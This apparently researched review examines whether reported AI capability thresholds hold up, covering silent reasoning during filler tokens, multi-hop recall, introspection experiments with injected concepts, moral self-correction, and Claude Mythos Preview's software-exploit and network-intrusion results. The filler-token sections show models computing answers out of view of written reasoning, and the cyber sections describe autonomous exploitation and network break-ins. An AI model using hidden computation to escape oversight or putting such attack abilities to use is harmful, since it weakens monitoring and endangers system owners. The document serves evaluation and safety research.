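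Early tests found little benefit from giving models filler such as dots. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues saw no benefit when they replaced written reasoning with dots, and that Pfau and colleagues got small networks to use filler only by training them to do so. Further tests in 2023 found no gain for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. GPT-4 gained about 10 points on GSM8K but showed no clear gain on three other kinds of mathematics.

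In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested newer models on 907 fairly easy competition problems. The prompt contained ten solved examples and an instruction to reply with only a number. In one condition the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem, and in another the problem appeared five times. The table lists some of the models roughly in order of release.

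| Model | Immediate answer | With filler | Problem stated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2% | not tested | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 20.9% | not tested | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.2% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
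| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |

Opus 4.5's gain of about 6 points is well established, because the comparison uses the same problems with and without filler (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). But Opus 4.5 was not the first model with this ability. Greenblatt names Opus 3, from March 2024, as the first to benefit measurably. The evidence for Opus 3 is weak, since its p-value is 0.016, and if repeats helped none of the 21 models tested, at least one would still do that well about 28% of the time. The evidence for Sonnet 3.5, released three months later, is strong. Whichever model was first, the ability existed for about a year and a half before anyone reported it.

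Not every newer model has the ability, as GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, gained nothing. Without help, it scored 20.9%, the same as Sonnet 3.5, so a lack of basic skill at the problems can't explain the difference between them. Greenblatt thinks models start to benefit from repeats at a fairly sharp capability threshold, after which the benefit stays about the same, while the benefit from filler grows more smoothly. That threshold can't be a particular score on the test, because GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 3.5 had the same score but different gains.

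A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested a simpler explanation. The prompt included a statement that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, and that statement might only have signalled that a correct answer was expected. Greenblatt tested this explanation on Opus 4.5.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, described as extra space | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
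| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1% |
| Extra space promised, but no filler | 45.8% |

The gain therefore comes from the filler, not from the promise. The kind of filler hardly matters, since dots and lorem ipsum placeholder text worked about as well as numbers.

### Silent recall in several steps

Some questions require a model to recall one fact before it can look up another, such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" A companion study, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026), tested models on such questions and required them to answer immediately.

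| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best of three prompts | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%, so GPT-4 already had a slight ability to do the two-step task but showed none on the three-step one. No model did much better than chance on four steps. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong, and estimated a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the results.

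Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 was 8 points ahead on the mathematics problems. Greenblatt guessed, in reply to a reader, that Opus 4.5 may be a smaller model, since it costs a third as much. Opus 4.5 could recall the individual facts, since it answered 99.7% of the single-step questions correctly. It could also follow several steps without writing them down when it didn't have to recall the facts. When the prompt included tables of all the possible facts, and the question and tables were repeated, it correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than three quarters of the four-step ones. Its weakness was therefore in recalling facts one after another without writing them down.

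The choice of facts also affected how the models compared. On two-step questions about better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, narrowing the gap from 29 points to one. Greenblatt suspects that Gemini is unusually good at remembering obscure award winners.

Single questions can be even more misleading. In January 2023, researcher Leo Gao asked on a prediction site whether, by 2026, models would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died, without written reasoning. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got this right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did in 128 attempts. On a larger set of similar questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored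 36.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3%, so Gao's question had overstated Gemini's ability and understated Opus's.

### What happens during the filler

In a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Brauer and colleagues examined the internals of two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. They first confirmed that both benefit from filler.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
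| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

DeepSeek-V3 gained only 2 points from filler on Greenblatt's competition problems, but filler nearly doubled its score on equations. A study that used only the competition problems could easily have placed it below the threshold. The ability is not universal among large models, since a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 gained a little on the letter task and nothing on addition.

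The researchers then used a technique called the logit lens, which translates the activity at a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. When the model had to add two recalled numbers, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, which means the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

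A number can be present in a model's activity without the model using it, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model does. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored activity at the filler positions from the first question into the second. The first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and became the model's answer in 13% of pairs. This shows that the filler contributes to the answer, but most answers did not switch completely, so the filler is only one of the places where the model computes the answer.

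Filler placed before the question did not help, as expected if the model uses filler for calculation, since it cannot start on a problem it hasn't read. It also didn't matter who wrote the filler. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, rose from 28.7% to 45.8% on the equations when it wrote out 25 numbers itself. These results explain how the ability works in models that have it, but nobody has yet made the same measurements in an older open model that gains nothing from filler. Doing so could show whether the numbers from the calculation never appear in that model's filler or appear there without affecting the answer.

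### Noticing an injected concept

Introspection here has a narrow meaning: a model's ability to report accurately on its own internal activity. Conversation alone cannot show whether a model has this ability, because models are trained on a great deal of human introspection and can imitate it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Lindsey therefore changed the internal activity deliberately, so that there was a known right answer to check the model's reports against.

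Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activity as it read a request to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern that represents bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success if the model answered yes, named the concept, responded coherently, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes trials in which the model could have inferred the injection from what it had already written about bread.

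Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best of the nine Claude models tested, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. None of the nine reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which by the rule of three puts the false-alarm rate below about 3%. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions.

Lindsey suggests that introspection improves with general capability, but Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are consecutive versions of one model, so they are close to a single data point. Among the other seven models, success was not strongly related to capability. Some older models tended to refuse the task, and versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse less often did better, though some of these also gave many false positives. Models with no post-training did no better than chance at detecting whether an injection had occurred.

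### A failed replication on the wrong layers

Outsiders can't repeat the test on Claude because they have no access to its internal activity. One independent researcher tried it on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model, using Lindsey's prompt and criteria. The model succeeded in none of 400 trials and raised no false alarms in 80 control trials. At low strengths it never mentioned the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of gibberish. The researcher tentatively attributed Claude's success to something specific in Anthropic's post-training.

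Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, got a positive result from the same model. They tested 821 concepts, compared with two in the failed replication, and injected them at eight layers from 20 to 90. Llama did best at layer 30, where it reported an injection in 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. It raised no false alarms in 50 trials.

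The failed replication tried only layers 70, 84, 90 and 100. It concentrated on layer 84 of 126 because Claude had done best about two thirds of the way through. In Lederman and Mahowald's test, Llama named the right concept only 0.7% of the time at layer 80. At that rate, 400 independent trials would all fail about 6% of the time, and more often under the failed replication's stricter criteria, so the two results are compatible. The failed replication also used compressed weights, which may have lowered the success rate further, but using a layer chosen for Claude to test Llama is probably enough to explain the failure.

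### Are the models only saying yes?

Lederman and Mahowald also tested Qwen3-235B, which reported injections 53.9% of the time at its best layer and reported none in 30 trials without injections. But an injection can make a model more likely to say yes even if the model doesn't detect it, and trials without injections can't reveal this. Lederman and Mahowald therefore injected concepts while asking similar questions whose answer was clearly no. At one of the better layers, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many other layers, it was as likely to report injections into another model as into itself.

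At the better layers, Qwen answered yes more often to the real question than to any of these controls, so the tendency to agree doesn't explain the whole effect. But another study attributed all of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success on yes-or-no questions to such a tendency.

The models also seem to have very little information about what they have detected. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the real concept was. Correct guesses came later in Qwen's answers than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is odd and then guesses what it is.

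Models that report injections may only be noticing that something is unusual, whether it comes from the prompt or from a direct change to their internal activity. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that steered the model towards a concept through the prompt, without directly changing its internal activity. Four open models often called these injections too, even when told to distinguish between the two. Claude might do better, but Lindsey's design cannot show this because every unusual trial was also an injection.

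### Size, post-training or prompt?

The best evidence on post-training comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested OLMo 3.1 32B at each stage of its training, so size and architecture stayed the same. Before post-training, and after training on example answers, the model raised so many false alarms that its reports were useless. It first became reliable after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Its rate of correct detections minus false alarms rose from −11.5 points to +9.8.

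Macar and colleagues then briefly trained copies of the earlier model themselves. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the difference to +14.4 points, while training on the better answers alone left it at −13.5. The contrast between answers therefore mattered more than their content. None of this training was about introspection, and no single topic in it was necessary for the increase.

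Post-training can also hide the ability. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They think models learn in post-training to deny having thoughts.

The prompt can have an equally large effect. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking the model about it. They measured the probability of "yes" directly and varied the background document in the prompt. The table shows some of their results alongside those of the other two groups. The groups used different layers, injection strengths and measures, so the rows are not a ranking.

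| Model and condition | Yes, with injection | Yes, without | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma 3 27B, no post-training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | Macar and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B, finished model | 10.8% | 0% | Macar and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | Macar and colleagues |
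| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |

The document explained how a model might have access to its earlier activity and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. False alarms rose by only 0.6 points, which suggests that the document did not merely encourage Qwen to say yes. Some of the increase in detections may still be unrelated to introspection, because injection also raised the probability of yes by up to 25.8 points on factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

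No prompt suits every model. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Qwen did even better, at 84%, with a page of meaningless text followed by a vaguer question. Claude's answers also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

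The evidence for a size threshold is the weakest of the three. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that five models with 2 to 26 billion parameters beat chance on related tasks, while a model with 1 billion did not reliably do so. On one task, comparing the strengths of injections, three Gemma 4 models scored about 85%, 90% and 95% in order of size, which looks like gradual improvement rather than a threshold. But Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether their activity had changed, and none beat chance in more than 78,000 measurements.

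The small models in Ferrara's study did contain the information needed to report a change. A simple statistical program could determine from a model's activity whether there had been a change, with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model that Ferrara trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but expressed less confidence in it after a real change. Small models therefore have more trouble reporting these changes than registering them, and training can correct this.

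Size may well make detection more frequent or less dependent on the prompt. In Macar and colleagues' tests, for example, a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen3-235B, though these models differ in much besides size. Post-training has the strongest support as a cause, because the OLMo comparison changed little else. The prompt and the layer and strength of the injection determine whether a researcher sees the ability. Lindsey's ranking of the Claude models does not separate the effects of these factors.

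### Correcting bias on instruction

The claim about moral self-correction is older and concerns only model size. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's models to avoid biased or otherwise harmful answers. Models with at least 22 billion parameters could do so, and the ability generally improved with size and with training on human feedback. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that models of this size can follow instructions and have learned what concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination mean.

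Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, tested seven open models with 355 million to 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to supply a pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation, and "they" counted as the fair answer. In the other, the models had to answer questions such as which of two people did something, without enough information to tell, so the correct answer was that it couldn't be known. The researchers ran both tests with and without an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

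| Model | Parameters | Effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (two sizes) | 355 and 774 million | Could not follow the answer format |
| OLMo | 1 billion | No improvement, or worse |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | Improved |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 7, 13 and 70 billion | Improved |

Liu and colleagues put the new threshold at 3.8 billion parameters. Three of their models below 22 billion improved, so the original threshold of 22 billion is not a general minimum. But 3.8 billion isn't a convincing minimum either. Phi-3, the model of that size, had been through instruction and safety training, while the smaller models that failed, GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, had not. Phi-3's success could therefore be due to its training, its size or both. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no open model family covered the whole range of sizes with the same architecture and training.

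On the questions without enough information, Phi-3 also did better than all the Llama 2 models, including the one 18 times its size, which suggests that training matters more than size here. Evidence against a threshold of 22 billion parameters existed before Ganguli and colleagues proposed it. Liu and colleagues cite 2021 work in which Schick and colleagues got GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to reduce its own bias when told to.

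Size still seemed to matter when the models had to explain how to avoid bias before answering. Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama benefited from this on every test, and it gained more from this than from the plain instruction. Because this result comes from one model, it may be no more of a threshold than the others.

The term "moral self-correction" overstates what the models are doing. When Liu and colleagues explicitly told them to answer with "they", every model with at least 3.8 billion parameters was almost perfectly fair. When told to be biased, the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llamas became more biased on every test. The models' ability to follow instructions explains both results. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) goes further, arguing that models are not morally sensitive and make poor use of feedback on their answers.

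### Which thresholds held

The date in the filler claim has held up best. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing on Greenblatt's problems, and every clear gain except GPT-4's on GSM8K comes from a model released in 2024 or later. But GPT-5.1 shows that being newer is not enough, and whether a model such as DeepSeek-V3 appears to have the ability depends on the task.

The introspection claim first covered two of Anthropic's largest models and now covers open models with about 30 billion parameters, mainly because researchers changed the layer, the prompt and the post-training. The finding that models without post-training cannot introspect reliably has held up. The minimum size for moral self-correction fell from 22 billion parameters to 3.8 billion because later small models had better training. Ganguli and colleagues may still have been right about their own models, which nobody outside Anthropic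 could retest.

Retests tend to lower thresholds because one success in a smaller or older model is enough to do so, while a failure in a larger model could always result from a flawed test. A newly reported threshold is therefore best treated as an upper limit on where the ability begins until researchers have looked for that ability in weaker models, using settings chosen for those models.

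## Did finding and exploiting software flaws become possible only with Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected companies and open-source developers because it was unusually good at attacking software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user asked it to. They wrote that Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Security firms then tried to get the same results from older and smaller models, and reached opposite conclusions largely because they gave the models different amounts of help.

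### Two abilities in one claim

Finding a flaw means recognising a mistake in a program that an attacker could misuse. Exploiting it means writing an attack that uses it, for example to take control of the computer. Anthropic claimed a leap in both, but its comparisons with older models are mostly about exploits.

A few weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, produced two exploits, which worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's defences removed. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. Mythos Preview was far better at the task, but Opus 4.6 already had a slight ability to write exploits, at about $2,000 each.

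Another test ran each model once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst failure it caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never higher. Mythos reached the fifth level, full control of the program, on ten targets. If the two models were equally likely to reach the fifth level, all ten successes would come from Mythos about once in 1,000 such tests.

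More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos had found were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. Outsiders' retests therefore cover only a handful of published examples, mainly a simpler flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a harder one in OpenBSD, another operating system.

### One function, with hints

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, the chief scientist of the security firm AISLE, gave models the most help. He copied out the faulty function (a section of a program that does one job), explained where its input came from, and asked eight small or cheap models to assess it. All eight spotted the simpler flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. One model fully explained the harder flaw, another came close, and a third, Qwen3 32B, assessed the code as robust.

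A reader then found that one of the successful models also reported a flaw in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort reran most of the models on both versions.

| Model | Warnings about faulty code | Warnings about repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
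| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |

GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that never raised a false alarm. Across all the models, 13 of the 19 runs on repaired code ended in a false alarm, so a warning was only about 1.5 times as likely on faulty code as on repaired code. On the faulty code, the models usually described the actual mistake, but someone who didn't already know the answer would have had to check every explanation.

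Fort acknowledges that his prompts often contained hints and that the models would do worse if they had to search a whole program. He also argues that a good harness narrows the search, so that a model examines one suspicious function at a time. That is true, but the harness would also pass on many sound functions. If one function in 1,000 were faulty and the false-alarm rate were 68%, as it was here, the model would raise about 680 false alarms along with the one correct warning. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a freshly repaired function still looks much like a faulty one.

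### A whole file, or a file in pieces

Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning software, gave models less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It asked five models to find the vulnerability in a whole file, then repeated the test with only the faulty function. Each model had eight runs per test. For the whole-file test, the table counts runs in which the model named the right function, even if it reported something else first. For the single-function test, it counts runs in which the model identified at least part of the flaw.

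| Model | Simpler flaw, whole file | Simpler flaw, one function | Harder flaw, whole file | Harder flaw, one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 3 or 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The entry for DeepSeek is uncertain because Semgrep's own tables disagree. Both tables show much better results than Semgrep's summary, which states that no model found the two flaws "without extremely revealing hints". GPT-5.4 twice picked out the simpler flaw as its main finding when given the whole file. When given the right function, which is a large hint, four of the five models found at least part of the harder flaw every time.

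However, only 4 of the 40 single-function runs on the harder flaw described all three parts of it, and in one of those DeepSeek still concluded that the code was safe. Most of the whole-file runs that named the right function listed a mistaken finding before it, so a programmer with time to check only the first finding would usually have missed the flaw.

By the calculation described earlier, eight failures are also consistent with a success rate as high as 31%. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost almost $20,000. Those runs covered many files, so nobody can tell from them how often Mythos would find this flaw in eight attempts at the right file. Semgrep could not test this because it had no access to Mythos.

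Vidoc Security, which also sells an AI security product, split up the file in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. The model first planned how to divide the file into chunks. Separate agents running the same model then examined one chunk each, and could read the rest of the project to check their suspicions. Vidoc Security tried GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 three times on each of five cases:

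| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (simpler flaw) | found in 3 of 3 runs | found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD (harder flaw) | found in 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Botan, a security library | found in 3 of 3 | found in 3 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, video software | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL, a security library | partial | partial |

Opus 4.6 succeeded on the harder flaw in all three of Vidoc's runs, but never named the right function in eight runs of Semgrep's whole-file test. If the two setups were equally good, all three successes would fall to Vidoc by chance only once in 165 times. Vidoc split the file, which probably explains much of the difference, although the firms also graded answers differently. Even when given only the right function, Opus 4.6 produced what Semgrep counted as a complete explanation in just one of eight runs.

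Dividing a file into chunks is fair help because it takes no knowledge of the flaw. But Vidoc also chose files that it knew to be faulty, whereas Anthropic had Claude rank a project's files by how promising they looked. Vidoc also doesn't report how many false alarms there were. The FreeBSD file alone had 42 chunks, and an agent that found the flaw in one of them might have wrongly flagged many others.

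Older models could therefore recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as evidence of a leap. The retests don't show that these models would have found the flaws if given a whole project to search, and they cover too little to show how the models would do on the thousands of flaws that Anthropic could not describe.

All four companies had a commercial interest in the answer. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell systems built around AI models, so they gain if customers believe the harness matters more than the model. Anthropic gains if customers believe its model is unique. Fort's transcripts and Semgrep's results for each run are useful partly because readers can use them to check the headlines.

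### More skill, or more searching?

The number of flaws that software makers reported rose steeply after the announcement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research group that tracks AI progress, counted serious flaws at 21 organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so they were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

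Firefox provides a closer comparison. Expert Insights' *Claude's Mythos Model Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 271 flaws after a search with Mythos, compared with 22 after an earlier search with Opus 4.6. The larger number for Mythos is more impressive because Opus 4.6 searched first, when the easy flaws were still there to find. However, the comparison doesn't control for spending or the amount of code searched. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, described the advance more in terms of cost than capability.

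Curl, a program for transferring data, has had more security checks than almost any other program. According to Epoch AI, Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. That is plausible, but Mythos was also at a disadvantage because several of those tools had searched curl first, and even a far better model can't find flaws that someone has already fixed. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run Mythos and the older tools on the same old version of the code.

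Epoch AI concluded that Mythos might be as good at finding flaws as an elite human researcher, but that its advantage over earlier models on a fixed budget was unclear. It thought Mythos had improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious. If so, Mythos improved at the skill that most of the small models lacked when Fort gave them repaired code. A test that counts only correctly identified flaws would not detect this improvement.

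By August, customers could use Mythos through one of Anthropic's security products, and Semgrep included it in a larger comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026). The test covered one class of flaw, in which a program lets users reach data that belongs to someone else. Mythos found 20 of the 144 known flaws (13.9%), which placed it 15th of 17 configurations. Claude Opus 4.7, an older and less specialised model, found 23.5%. For both models, 80% of warnings were correct.

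The comparison changed much more than the model, so it does not refute Anthropic's claim. Mythos ran only in Anthropic's harness, which was looking for many classes of flaw at once, while the other models ran with a standard prompt. A language model judged the Mythos results, whereas a fixed matching program judged the rest. Semgrep discloses these differences. It also reports that the share of flaws GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses, which is a good reason to take the differences seriously. The ranking therefore cannot show that Mythos is worse than Opus 4.7 at finding this class of flaw, let alone flaws in general.

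### Exploits on shared benchmarks

The evidence for a leap in exploiting flaws is much stronger. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported results from two new academic benchmarks. Both give the model a known flaw, so it only has to develop the exploit.

ExploitBench contains 41 flaws from the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Every model used the same harness, with up to 300 turns per attempt, and a program checked which of 16 stages on the way to full control each attempt reached. Over six attempts per flaw, Mythos achieved full control on 21 of the 41. No other model did so in the shared harness, but one did on 2 flaws with a private harness, so the complete absence of this ability in older models was partly a result of the test conditions.

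The change was less abrupt in the intermediate stages. All the models could trigger the flaws, and models from Opus 4.6 onward made some progress beyond that, but only Mythos could reliably get past the next line of defence. An evaluator who recorded only full control would have seen no sign of the ability until Mythos, and would have missed the progress one generation earlier. Performance in the later stages still jumped with Mythos.

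ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws. It has a two-hour limit and uses each developer's own harness. Mythos succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Including attacks through a flaw other than the intended one raises the totals to 226 and 36, which lowers the ratio from about ten to six. Opus 4.6 was again much weaker, but it could still exploit some flaws. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, although the academics behind ExploitBench verified the results on that benchmark.

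Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. On this evidence, Mythos's advance was unusually large but still an extension of earlier progress. It reached in April a level that the trend would probably have reached later in the year.

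People who thought GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview may have had good reason. Anthropic had two checkpoints (saved versions) of Mythos Preview, and some evaluators had tested the earlier one. Epoch AI found that this version was close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference. A claim about what Mythos Preview can or can't do is therefore incomplete without the version.

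### Breaking into simulated networks

A real attack combines many steps, so AISI builds simulated company networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, while Opus 4.6 failed in all 10 of its attempts. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would go to Mythos by chance about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed is more informative. Mythos averaged 22 and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

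Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving at that limit, so no model had reached its maximum performance. The network contained a planted route and had no defenders. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly protected networks once it had access to them, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

In May, AISI tested a newer Mythos checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint. Completing this network was therefore exclusive to Mythos for only a few weeks. The newer checkpoint's lead over GPT-5.5 is also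 weak evidence that it is more capable, since chance would produce a lead at least this large nearly one time in five if the two were equally capable.

AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no planted route. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had broken in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

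| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain this contrast. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, twelve successes for one model and three failures for the other would happen by chance only 1 time in 455. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its networks before.

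The test conditions limit what the result shows. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that Zero Energy had automatic protections but no security team responding to attacks, and that it was smaller than most company networks. It also reports that a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended, though no passwords. The models therefore started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in, so the test cannot show how well they would have broken in from outside.

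GPT-5.6 Sol failed where GPT-6 Astra succeeded, but AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol is also OpenAI's cheaper line, so the two models differ in product tier as well as generation. Testing GPT-6.2 Sol on the same network would show how much of the gain also appears in a newer model from the cheaper line.

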